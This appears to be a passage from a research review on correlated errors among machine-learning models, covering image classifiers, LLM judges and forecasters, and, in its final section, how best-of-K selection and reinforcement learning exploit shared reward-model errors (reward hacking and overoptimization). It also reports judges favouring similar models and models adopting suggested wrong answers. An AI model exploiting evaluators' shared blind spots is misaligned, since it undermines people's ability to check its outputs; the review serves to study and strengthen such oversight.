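Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues conclude that two models' errors are most correlated when the models differ only in random seed, and progressively less correlated when they differ in hyperparameters, architecture, objective or dataset, in that order. ALIGN, which was trained on a different dataset from the ResNet-50, is slightly less accurate at 75.5%, but averaging the two models' predictions gives 83.4%. Averaging two models that differ only in seed gains about one point.

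The middle of the order is less certain. Only two models differ in objective, and ViT-B/16, which differs in architecture, has more independent errors than both of them and one of the four models in the dataset group.

The steps are also hard to separate cleanly, because researchers who change the dataset usually change the objective, architecture and settings to suit it. ALIGN learned to match pictures with their captions and, in this comparison, was not trained on ImageNet's labels. When Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues fitted its final layer to those labels, its accuracy rose to 84.7%, and the published figures imply that its error correlation with the ResNet-50 rose from 0.37 to 0.48. ALIGN's errors may therefore have been less correlated with the ResNet-50's partly because it had not been trained on the same labels.

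Averaging works well for such pairs partly because, when only one model is right, it tends to be the more confident one and so can outweigh the other. CLIP-S tended to be more confident than the ResNet-50 on images that only CLIP-S got right, and the ResNet-50 tended to be more confident on images that only it got right. Two models that differed only in random seed showed no such pattern. CLIP-S was better at human-made objects, and the ResNet-50 was better at animals and other natural subjects.

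These results also qualify the earlier finding that weaker models add little. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues reached 86.7% accuracy by combining a model that scored 82.9% with models that scored no higher than 77.4%. But even ALIGN misclassified 53% of the images that the ResNet-50 misclassified, compared with about 25% if their errors had been independent. Hard images and faulty labels may explain part of that excess.

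### Tests from 2026

Changing the seed also added little independence in a small test with language models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) trained two copies of Qwen-2.5-7B to judge answers, using the same procedure but different seeds. Their errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Adding the second copy raised the effective number of models by only 0.11. The test covered only one pair, so the exact figures may not hold for other seeds.

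*HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) describes twelve fine-tuning runs that varied both the seed and the number of training examples, from 2,000 to 3,000. On 1,000 test items, all twelve runs were right on 92.0% and all were wrong on 1.8%. On the remaining 6.2%, some runs were right and others wrong. The version entered in the competition made 35 errors, and 18 of them were common to all twelve runs.

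Changing the amount of training data had little effect on which items the models got wrong. Pairs of runs trained on the same number of examples shared 60% of the errors made by either run, compared with 57% for pairs trained on different numbers. However, the smaller training sets were subsets of the larger ones, so this does not test whether models trained on independently collected data would share as many errors.

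Seeds can matter more than objectives. *Collapse, Not Invariance* (2026) compared eight training objectives for a detector of fake speech, with three seeds each, on five collections of recordings. Depending on the collection, the typical standard deviation in error rate between seeds was 0.064 to 0.117, while the standard deviation between the eight objectives' averages was 0.013 to 0.056. One objective had an average error rate of 0.307 with one seed and 0.575 with another. These figures measure how often the detectors failed, not whether they failed on the same recordings, but they show that models differing only in seed don't necessarily behave similarly.

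### When a new seed changes the rule

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) explain why seeds can matter so much. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on familiar data but may behave differently elsewhere. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in seed. Accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary ImageNet photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

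The copies also disagreed more on unfamiliar images. Pairs gave different answers for 24.5% of ImageNet photographs in 113 categories and 50.9% of ObjectNet photographs, which show objects from the same categories in unusual positions and settings.

Ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease also differed more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Two of the copies had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one.

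Random seeds also changed how much BERT models relied on a particular spurious feature. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each version twenty times to score how similar two sentences are. They then measured whether the models rated a profession as closer to "a woman" when more women work in it. The correlation with US employment figures ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7 across the models, although their scores on the ordinary test ranged only from 0.87 to 0.90.

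McCoy and colleagues' 100 copies of BERT varied widely on swapped sentences, but all failed on some other sentences for which the word-overlap rule gives the wrong answer. In each example below, the second sentence does not follow from the first, and guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Example | Worst copy | Best copy | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The doctor saw the nurse and the lawyer" / "The nurse saw the lawyer" | 12% | 72% | 45% |
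| "The doctor visited the lawyer" / "The lawyer visited the doctor" | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| "The student was stopped by the doctor" / "The student stopped the doctor" | 0% | 4% | 1% |
| "The judge resigned, or the doctor slept" / "The doctor slept" | 0% | 3% | Below 1% |

Comparing copies would reveal many errors of the first two kinds. But on the passive sentences in the third row, the failure share θ averages 0.99, so two random copies disagree on at most about 2% of pairs. An engineer who had seen the copies disagree about swapped sentences might wrongly assume they would also disagree about passives.

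The copies that did better on word-overlap sentences may have found a different kind of solution from the others. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work that sorted the 100 copies by whether a path of low training loss connects their weights. This produced two groups, which almost matched the groups that did well and badly on these sentences.

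In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) found a similar split in networks that decide whether two objects are identical. Their seeds differed only in the order of the training examples. They fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer on pairs of squiggles and tested it on handwritten characters, coloured shapes and photographs of objects. Four of five seeds were right nearly every time, and the fifth did much worse on all three test sets. When they fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on handwritten characters, two of five seeds were much less accurate than the other three.

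But most of the successful transformers shared another unintended rule. In a second test, each "different" pair was a character and its mirror image. The median accuracy of the same five networks fell from 97.7% to 51.6%, because they called nearly every pair "same". So at least three of the five scored near chance, including at least two of the four that had done well before. Comparing these networks' answers would have revealed the failure to recognise new objects but missed most of the errors on mirror images.

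### What makes seeds split or agree

D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with what they call structural failure, in which a model needs the spurious feature to get the best score on familiar data. They cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks could carry information that the lesion's appearance did not, so ignoring them would have lowered accuracy. In such cases, training favors the same feature in every copy of the model.

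When two rules score equally well on the training data, as they do on the hospital's, every run may still learn the same one because it is much easier to learn. Runs with different seeds learn different rules only when neither the training data nor the inductive bias determines which rule is learned.

### Digits on photographs

In a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Hidayat (2026) varied how easily networks could learn a spurious feature. The task was to recognise black handwritten digits on photographic backgrounds from CIFAR-10. Each digit had its own set of backgrounds, so a network could learn the labels from the backgrounds alone. This is easy with one background per digit but takes much more memorising with 64. For the test, Hidayat reassigned the backgrounds to different digits.

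With four backgrounds per digit, a single small network was right 37.5% of the time, and averaging eight networks raised this only to 42.1%. With eight backgrounds, averaging raised accuracy from 71.3% to 88.4%. With 32 or more, single networks exceeded 91%, and averaging added little. Averaging therefore helped most at intermediate difficulty, where θ was close to neither 0 nor 1 on most images.

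With eight backgrounds, the share of answers that matched the background's original digit also fell, from 26.9% for one network to 16.3% for the ensemble. This share and the ensemble's accuracy total more than 100%, so some backgrounds must still have matched the correct digit after the reassignment. Hidayat notes that the measure does not show whether individual networks relied less on backgrounds or their mistakes cancelled out.

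The benefit also depended on the loss. The main results used mean squared error. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the reported differences imply accuracies of about 38% for one network and 37% for eight at the same setting. Larger networks relied more on the backgrounds. With eight backgrounds per digit, two larger designs reached only 13.0% and 26.6% accuracy, compared with 71.3% for the small one. Hidayat did not test the result on real photographs with natural spurious features.

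### Averaging different mistakes

An average can be right even when every model in it is wrong. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, illustrate this with classifiers for dogs, cows and camels. In the training images, cows stand on grass and camels have brown fur. Two models both use the animal's shape, but one also relies on the background and the other on the fur. A brown dog on grass gets these scores:

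| | Dog | Cow | Camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that uses shape and background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Model that uses shape and fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Averaging the two models' predictions keeps the full weight of the shape, which supports "dog" in both, and halves the weight of each spurious feature, because these support different wrong answers. If both models relied on the background, the average would still be "cow".

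Spurious features that fail independently rarely point to the same wrong class. In Lin and colleagues' theoretical model, each spurious feature becomes random with probability p in new conditions, and is then equally likely to point to any of three classes. At p = 0.9, one feature points to a wrong class 60% of the time, but two features point to the same wrong class only 18% of the time (2 × 0.3²).

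In Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues' pairs of models, averaging the two models' outputs corrected a small share of the images that both had missed. The share was 1.3% when the second model differed only in its random seed, 3% when it had a different architecture and 7% when it was trained on a different dataset.

Averaging also requires models of similar confidence, because a very confident wrong model can outweigh the rest. Lin and colleagues found that fine-tuned models were often overconfident on unfamiliar images. Training them to be less overconfident improved the combined model's accuracy by about 1.9 percentage points on average across five ImageNet variants.

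Averaging the models' probabilities cannot correct a yes-or-no classification that every model gets wrong. If every model gives "healthy" a probability above 50% for a sick patient, so does their average.

### Lower correlation with more shared errors

The average pairwise correlation between models' errors can fall while the number of errors common to all of them rises, because pairwise correlations do not determine how often three or more models fail together. Suppose the hospital tests two ensembles of three models on 100 X-rays, and every model makes 20 errors.

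| | Three seeds | Three architectures |
|---|---|---|
| Errors shared by each pair | 12 | 10 |
| Error correlation of each pair | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Errors shared by all three | 5 | 10 |

The three architectures look more diverse, but a disagreement alarm would miss twice as many of their errors. This could happen if changing the architecture made the models fail on different blurred images while all three still relied on the drain. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues' main comparison paired each model with the same ResNet-50, so their correlations do not show how many images every model in a larger ensemble would get wrong.

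## Shared errors among large language models

Few organisations can afford to train a large language model ten times with new random seeds. People who want to check a language model's answer usually compare it with one from another company's model, hoping that different developers, data and designs will lead to different mistakes.

### Hundreds of models on the same questions

Kim and colleagues tested this hope on more than 350 models, mostly using answers already recorded on two public leaderboards, Stanford's HELM and one run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. On each leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer much more often than expected by chance.

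| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer (average pair) | Expected from random choice | Pairs above the random level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% | 97.5% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% | 100% |

The most extreme pair was Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra-X-V3. Both were wrong on about 22% of the HELM questions, and they gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models. This much overlap suggests an undisclosed connection, so a buyer can't always tell from the names whether two models are separate.

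They then used a regression to estimate how much each characteristic of a pair adds to its shared error when the others stay fixed. The outcome was the rate of identical wrong answers for the leaderboards and the correlation of errors for the 20 models that rated résumés. The last row sums the regression's three accuracy terms.

| Characteristic of the pair | Hugging Face | HELM | Résumé ratings |
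|---|---|---|---|
| Same company | +0.066 | +0.022 | +0.021 (not significant) |
| Same base architecture | +0.076 | No data | No data |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +0.050 | +0.135 | +0.086 |

On HELM, accuracy mattered about six times as much as a shared company. On Hugging Face, a shared company or architecture mattered slightly more than accuracy, and models of similar size also shared more errors. These characteristics explained between 34% and 62% of the variation in shared errors between pairs of models.

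Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA, their measure that adjusts for accuracy. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Faulty answer keys may explain part of this trend, and hard questions may explain part of the overlap in mistakes.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each of 20 firms ranks the same applicants with a randomly chosen model and interviews the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, whereas independent random rankings would leave out only 0.3%. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable, since all the firms were filling the same job.

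### Nine judges and a hundred annotators

Kohli got the effective number of 2.18 by testing nine models from seven companies as judges. Each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences from a dataset called MNLI and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The reference labels were unusually good because a hundred people had already labelled every pair, and Kohli treated their majority label as correct. Kohli repeated the test on a similar dataset called SNLI, on one that asks which of two hypotheses better explains a story (AlphaNLI), and on one that asks which of two answers is better (RewardBench).

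| Dataset | Effective number of judges | Majority vote right | Best single judge right | Prediction for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items (5.1%). If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The judges were unanimous on 319 items and right on 90.9% of them, so a unanimous verdict was wrong about once in 11 cases. With independent errors, it would have been wrong about once in 5,000.

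By these counts, an alarm that flagged every item on which the judges disagreed would have caught 90% of the majority's errors, because the judges were unanimous on only 29 of the 280 items the majority got wrong. But it would have flagged 681 of the 1,000 items in total, and the majority was right on most of those.

Other ways of combining the votes hardly helped. Kohli tried a method that estimates each judge's typical errors without the right answers, and another that gives more weight to judges with better records. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the majority vote's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges. A third method, which also accounts for correlations between the judges' errors, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI. Rewording the prompt made no difference, and asking the judges to reason step by step raised their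 average error correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

For comparison, Kohli estimated an effective number of 4.0 to 5.8 for simulated panels of ten people. The simulation draws ten labels at random from each item's hundred human labels. The draws are independent on any one item, so the effective number falls short of ten only because some items are harder than others, the effect Eckhardt and Lee described. The models fell considerably further short. However, ten real people who each labelled every item might share habits that persist across items, which the simulation leaves out.

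### Law, estimates and forecasts

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave fifteen models 305 four-option questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This figure may overstate the overlap compared with the 60% on HELM, because it measures agreement among all the models that failed a question, and high agreement is easy to reach when only one or two failed.

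A majority vote of the fifteen models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. All fifteen were wrong on only five questions, so flagging every question on which the models disagreed would miss very few errors, but it would flag at least 205 of the 305 questions.

Manrique and colleagues examined why the models failed on the ten hardest questions. Two questions depended on a document that the prompt did not include, one concerned a court ruling issued after the models were trained, and one had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Other failures look more like the result of a shared wrong rule, because the models tended to pick a concrete, plausible option when the right answer was "both" or "none of the above".

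Fortuna and Bertalanič tested fifteen small open models on estimation questions. The models shared a tendency to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, which shifted their answers towards about a million. In a typical model, this tendency explained only 17% of the variation in average error from question to question. After the researchers removed its effect, the models' errors still correlated at 0.60 to 0.69.

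Fortuna and Bertalanič also had copies of the same model discuss their estimates. In each of two rounds, every copy saw the others' answers and revised its own. In teams of five, the spread of answers fell by 93%, but the total error was only 2.1% lower than that of a single copy. An alarm based on disagreement between answers would have lost most of its signal after such a discussion, even though the answers were almost as wrong as before.

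*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports highly correlated forecasting errors among GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all with known outcomes. Spiro calculated each error by subtracting the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no) from the probability. The average correlation between models' errors was 0.77, and it was 0.78 after excluding questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training.

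This correlation is hard to interpret, because the same outcome enters both models' errors. Take two forecasters who choose probabilities at random, independently of each other and of the outcome. If their probabilities have variance s² and the outcomes have variance v, then

error correlation = v / (v + s²)

When half the events happen, v is 0.25. If the random probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.25, s² is 0.0625 and the correlation is 0.8. Two forecasters whose forecasts are unrelated would therefore have a slightly higher error correlation than the 0.77 for Spiro's models. Spiro contrasts the 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research, but the comparison is fair only if that research calculated errors in the same way on similar questions.

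Spiro's data contain better evidence of a shared error. All three models overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and averaging their forecasts would not remove this bias.

### Models that agree with each other more than with people

Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Validity*, tested more recent models on a task that requires judgement. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash read 100 extracts from online maths lessons and classified the reason for each student's mistake, such as a slip in calculation or a gap in understanding. The models could also answer that an extract contained too little information. Two people labelled the same extracts separately, then settled their differences without seeing the models' labels.

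Cohn and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, applied here to the labels themselves (0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement).

| Comparison | Kappa |
|---|---|
| One model with another | 0.76–0.78 |
| One model with the final human labels | 0.52–0.60 |
| The models' majority label with the final human labels | 0.57 |
| The two people, before they discussed their differences | 0.59 |

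The models mostly erred towards diagnosing a gap in understanding. The people decided that 21 extracts contained too little information to classify, but each model gave that answer for only 9 or 10. In one extract, the recording broke off before the student finished a calculation, but all three models still diagnosed a gap in understanding.

This looks like a shared rule of naming a fault even when the evidence is missing. The models may have learned it in training, or they may have picked it up from the prompt, since all three received the same instructions and 17 worked examples. The human labels are also uncertain, because the two people initially disagreed on 29 of the 100 extracts.

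### When one model checks another

People also use language models to mark other models' answers, and a judge that makes the same mistake as the model it marks will accept the mistake. Kim and colleagues replaced the HELM answer key with the answers of one strong model at a time. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, often most of all for models from its own company. Each judge also underestimated stronger models, because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had missed.

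Goel and colleagues had nine language models judge 39 models' written answers without an answer key. The 39 models also answered the same questions in multiple-choice form, which gave a separate measure of their accuracy and their similarity to each judge. All nine judges tended to give higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). The effect was not limited to models in the judge's own family, so choosing a judge from another company does not remove it.

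In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) studied how models respond to wrong answers that resemble their own. They had nine open models solve arithmetic problems many times and recorded each model's most common wrong answer to each problem. They then repeated the problem with a suggested answer, supposedly from a calculator or a user. The suggestion was either the model's usual mistake or another wrong number about equally far from the correct answer. Gemma-4-31B adopted its usual mistake 65% of the time and the other wrong numbers 6% of the time. Two 70-billion-parameter Llama models adopted their usual mistakes 99% of the time and the other numbers about 65% of the time.

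Kawada and Kellis describe this with a formula. Let v be the suggested wrong answer and y the right one, and let q and p be the probabilities that the model gives an answer before and after the suggestion. Then

log(p(v)/p(y)) = w · log(q(v)/q(y)) + t

Here t is the push from the suggestion, and w is the weight that the model's earlier leaning keeps. Perfectly rational updating would give w = 1, but the fitted values for the nine models lie between 0.20 and 0.65. For example, with w = 0.5 and t = 2, a model that already leaned towards the wrong answer with a log-odds of 3 moves to 3.5, and prefers the wrong answer to the right one with a probability of 97%. A model that leaned strongly against the wrong answer, with a log-odds of −8, moves to −2, which gives a probability of only 12%. So a second model is most likely to accept a first model's mistakes when it was already inclined to make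 them.

Asking a model to check another model's answer first may not stop it from adopting a wrong one. In logic puzzles, models that had correctly rejected a wrong solution when asked to check it still adopted it in 93% to 100% of cases when they received it as a suggestion.

Goel and colleagues also used small "supervisor" models to label training examples for larger "student" models. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 datasets, the students gained more on tasks where they were less similar to their supervisors. Goel and colleagues attribute this to complementary knowledge, meaning knowledge that the supervisor has and the student lacks.

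### Why the errors overlap

Two models can give the same wrong answer because they share a wrong rule, but also because the question is ambiguous, one wrong option is especially plausible, or the answer key is wrong.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested whether a tendency to favor certain option letters could explain why models give the same wrong answers. The two OpenAI models in one of Ding's experiments chose option D only about 16% of the time, compared with 25% if they had chosen each letter equally often. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions, and calculated how often their wrong answers would match if these letter preferences were the only link between them.

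| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Both wrong | Same wrong answer | Expected from letter habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 questions | 67% | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 questions | 71% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 questions | 50% | 27% (difference not significant) |

A preference for certain answer letters does not explain the overlap in the models' errors, though the samples are tiny and some of the answer keys may be wrong. All four models missed six of the questions, and on one of those, all four chose D when the answer key listed B.

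None of these studies rules out every other explanation.

| Study | What it allows for | What else could explain the overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Accuracy, company, architecture | Hard questions, tempting options, faulty keys |
| Goel and colleagues | Accuracy | Hard questions, tempting options, faulty keys |
| Kohli | How much people disagree about each item | Items that are hard only for models |
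| Manrique and colleagues | Expert review of the questions | Tempting options, missing documents |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | Suspect answers in the key, the pull towards a million | Misleading questions, shared gaps in knowledge |
| Spiro | Outcomes the models had probably seen | The outcome that enters both errors |
| Ding | Letter habits | Tempting options, faulty keys |
| Cohn and colleagues | Human labels made without seeing the models' labels | Shared instructions, ambiguous extracts |

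Kohli provides the best evidence on ambiguity. Grouping the MNLI items by how much people disagreed about them explained only 7% of the gap between the real panel and independent judges, or 14% when the items were divided into finer groups. Even on the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the panel's effective number of judges was only 2.67.

On 22 of the 51 items that every judge missed, fewer than half of the annotators had chosen the label counted as correct, so calling the judges wrong is questionable. The other 29 are better candidates for a shared wrong rule. The judges also shared a leaning toward "contradiction". They gave that answer on about half of the 51 items, though it was the correct label for only 16.5% of all items.

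Models may have learned some of their shared biases from the human writing they were trained on. Metaculus forecasters before the release of ChatGPT were most biased on largely the same topics as Spiro's models (correlation 0.87). This is consistent with that explanation, but the comparison covers only five topics.

The evidence suggests that models share some rules, such as naming a fault when evidence is missing. It does not show how much of the 60% on HELM comes from such rules, because hard questions, tempting options and faulty answer keys also contribute to it.

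### Older models and newer ones

Most of these numbers come from models that their developers have since replaced. Kim and colleagues, Goel and colleagues, and Spiro mainly tested models from 2024 or earlier. Fortuna and Bertalanič used open models with at most 72 billion weights and switched off their extended reasoning. Kohli's panel combined GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the Colombian study included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tutoring study is the most current, but it does not cover the newest models either.

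The error rates in the older studies are out of date, since newer models answer many more of these questions correctly. The overlap in errors between models seems to last longer. When Cohn and colleagues repeated their test with Gemini 3.6 Flash at maximum reasoning effort, the model's agreement with the human labels was 0.594, nearly the same as Gemini 3.5 Flash's 0.597.

Better models can make fewer shared errors overall and still weaken the alarm. The following figures are invented to illustrate this.

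| | Older pair | Newer pair |
|---|---|---|
| Each model wrong | 30% | 8% |
| Both wrong | 15% | 5% |
| Same answer when both are wrong | 50% | 80% |
| False agreement | 7.5% | 4% |
| Share of one model's errors that the alarm misses | 25% | 50% |

### Does it help to mix companies?

Choosing models from different companies helps a little. In Kohli's panel, the two same-company pairs had error correlations of about 0.44, and pairs from different companies averaged 0.39. Nine judges would have an effective number of 2.0 at the first correlation and 2.2 at the second. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each company, the effective number fell to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items.

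Other studies also find that which company made a model matters less than one might expect. Fortuna and Bertalanič could not detect a higher correlation within model families. Gorbett and colleagues found that mixing families lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but barely changed the rate of false agreement. In the Colombian study, Claude Opus 4.5 answered more like Gemini 3.1 Pro than like Claude Sonnet 4.5, but that comparison used raw agreement, which is a poor measure of shared error.

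Mixing models is still better than asking one model repeatedly. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's data, the errors of two answers correlated at 0.91 if they came from the same model and 0.59 if they came from different models. Thirty answers from the same model were therefore worth about 1.1 independent answers, and thirty from different models about 1.65. Combining five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with teams of copies of each model. But the mixture did no better than a team of copies of its best member, and none of the 4,928 mixtures they tried was significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model.

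A model's developer is a poor guide to which models to combine in a disagreement alarm. Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors had a correlation of 0.60 with those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 but only 0.16 with those of Llama 4 Scout, although all three models come from different companies. Kohli's estimates of the effective number stabilized after 200 to 300 labelled items, so it is often practical to measure the overlap in errors on the task at hand.

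## When a system is optimized against evaluators that share errors

The studies so far used inputs from a fixed source, such as a test set. With such inputs, a fault that affects one input in a thousand does harm about one time in a thousand. The risk is greater when a system searches for answers that its evaluators score highly, because the search also finds answers that every evaluator overrates.

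Developers of language models routinely run such searches. They first train a reward model, a network that scores answers, on pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one. In best-of-K selection, a language model writes K answers to a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the developers adjust the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Either method can raise the score by exploiting the reward model's errors, which researchers call reward hacking. If true quality falls while the score rises, they call it overoptimization.

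Suppose every reward model in an ensemble greatly overrates the same one answer in a thousand. A search through 100 candidates then has a 9.5% chance of turning up at least one such answer. The chance rises to 63% with 1,000 candidates and to nearly 100% with 10,000.

### How much error a search can exploit

Afrin and Shihab prove a limit on how much best-of-K selection overstates the quality of the answer it picks. Write the ensemble's average score for candidate k as

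R_k = q_k + b + e_k

Here q_k is candidate k's true quality, and e_k is the evaluators' average error on that candidate, which averages zero over the answers the language model might write. The offset b is the same for every candidate, so it does not affect which one wins. The winner's score overstates its quality by b plus its own e_k, and that e_k cannot exceed the largest among the K candidates.

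The proof assumes that large errors are no more common than in a normal distribution with variance v. Formally, E[exp(t·e_k)] ≤ exp(t²v/2) for every number t. The argument then runs as follows:

1. For any positive t, exp(t·max e_k) is at most the sum of exp(t·e_k) over all K candidates. Its expected value is therefore at most K·exp(t²v/2).
2. The exponential of an average never exceeds the average of the exponentials, so exp(t·E[max e_k]) is also at most K·exp(t²v/2).
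3. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives E[max e_k] ≤ (log K)/t + tv/2.
4. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2·log K / v), which gives

expected overstatement, apart from b ≤ √(2v·log K)

By a similar argument, the winner is on average at most twice this amount worse than the best candidate.

Suppose J evaluators have normally distributed errors with variance 1 and pairwise correlation ρ. Then v is 1 divided by the effective number of evaluators, and the limits are as follows.

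| Evaluators | v | K = 10 | K = 100 | K = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 2.15 | 3.03 | 4.29 |
| Ten, independent | 0.1 | 0.68 | 0.96 | 1.36 |
| Ten, ρ = 0.4 | 0.46 | 1.46 | 2.06 | 2.91 |
| Unlimited number, ρ = 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.36 | 1.92 | 2.71 |

Ten independent evaluators lower the limit by more than two thirds, but ten correlated ones lower it by only a third, and adding more correlated evaluators barely lowers it further. The limit is higher for 10 candidates scored by ten correlated evaluators than for 10,000 candidates scored by ten independent ones.

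A correlation of 0.4 is realistic. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports an average correlation of 0.42 between the errors of frontier judges from different companies, although those judges chose between two answers instead of giving scores. The errors of frontier judges and small open models had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five open models to six frontier ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.88 to 3.83.

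The table gives upper limits on the overstatement, which is usually smaller. If true quality is also normal with variance 1 and independent of the errors, error makes up, on average, a share v/(1 + v) of the winner's score advantage. That share is 50% for one evaluator, 9% for ten independent evaluators and 32% for the ten correlated ones. It does not depend on K, so more searching still improves the answers in this case. True quality can fall only if the errors follow a different pattern.

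### Rare, large errors

Suppose ten evaluators all overrate the same one in a thousand answers by 10 points and score the rest correctly. The variance of their average error is about 0.1, the same as for the ten independent evaluators. With 10,000 candidates, setting v to 0.1 would give a limit of 1.36 points, but the search would nearly always return an answer overrated by 10.

The theorem still holds, but its assumption fails for v = 0.1, because errors of 10 are far more common here than in a normal distribution with that variance. The smallest v that satisfies the assumption is about 7.2, which gives a limit of 11.5. An engineer might not notice the problem, since a random sample of 300 answers has a 74% chance of containing no faulty answers.

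The theorem also assumes that the candidates come from a known distribution. Afrin and Shihab extend it to adaptive searches, if the errors still meet the theorem's assumption about errors given the search's history so far. They do not claim that it covers reinforcement learning in which the language model keeps changing and this condition can fail.

### Tests on real reward models

Afrin and Shihab also measured overstatement with real reward models. Two small language models each wrote 32 answers per prompt, and a separate reward model stood in for true quality. Replacing one evaluator with a panel of four cut the overstatement from 1.19 to 0.80 for one language model and from 1.27 to 0.69 for the other. The quality gap between the selected answer and the best of the 32 shrank less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45. The four evaluators were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones,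 though noise in the stand-in may have made their errors look more correlated than they were.

A second test used grade-school maths problems with known answers and tried every combination of five reward models. Choosing among 32 candidate answers per problem, all five together picked a correct one for 10% of the problems, 2.8 percentage points more than single reward models on average. The language model was weak, and its 32 candidates included a correct answer for only 41% of the problems.

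Afrin and Shihab then tried to calculate a guaranteed limit from measured errors, without assuming a normal distribution. With 80 pairs of answers, the limit was too loose to be useful, and they estimate that a useful limit would require about 100,000 pairs.

### Different fine-tuning or different pretraining

Two studies from 2023 showed some of the benefits and limits of ensembles of reward models. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) had a large reward model label pairs of answers in place of human judges, then trained five much smaller reward models on the labels. The five started from the same pretrained model and differed only in their fine-tuning seed. In some experiments, the researchers reversed 25% of the labels at random to imitate disagreement between people.

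They then ran best-of-K selection with up to 12,500 candidates. Compared with single reward models, ensembles improved the final answers by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. In reinforcement learning, combining the ensemble's scores cautiously prevented overoptimization with only a small penalty for drifting from the original language model. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large, which made the answers worse.

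Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion using preferences from real people. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, varying the seed, which also changed the sample of text each model saw. They then fine-tuned each model five times, producing 25 reward models per task and size. On familiar data, the reward models' accuracy typically varied by only about one percentage point.

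The reward models differed much more under selection. When one of the largest picked the best of 64 summaries, the average score it gave was 2.21 points higher than for a single sample. The increase was 1.96 points when scored by reward models with the same pretraining, and 1.68 when scored by those with different pretraining. Models that shared pretraining therefore shared more of the errors that the selection had exploited.

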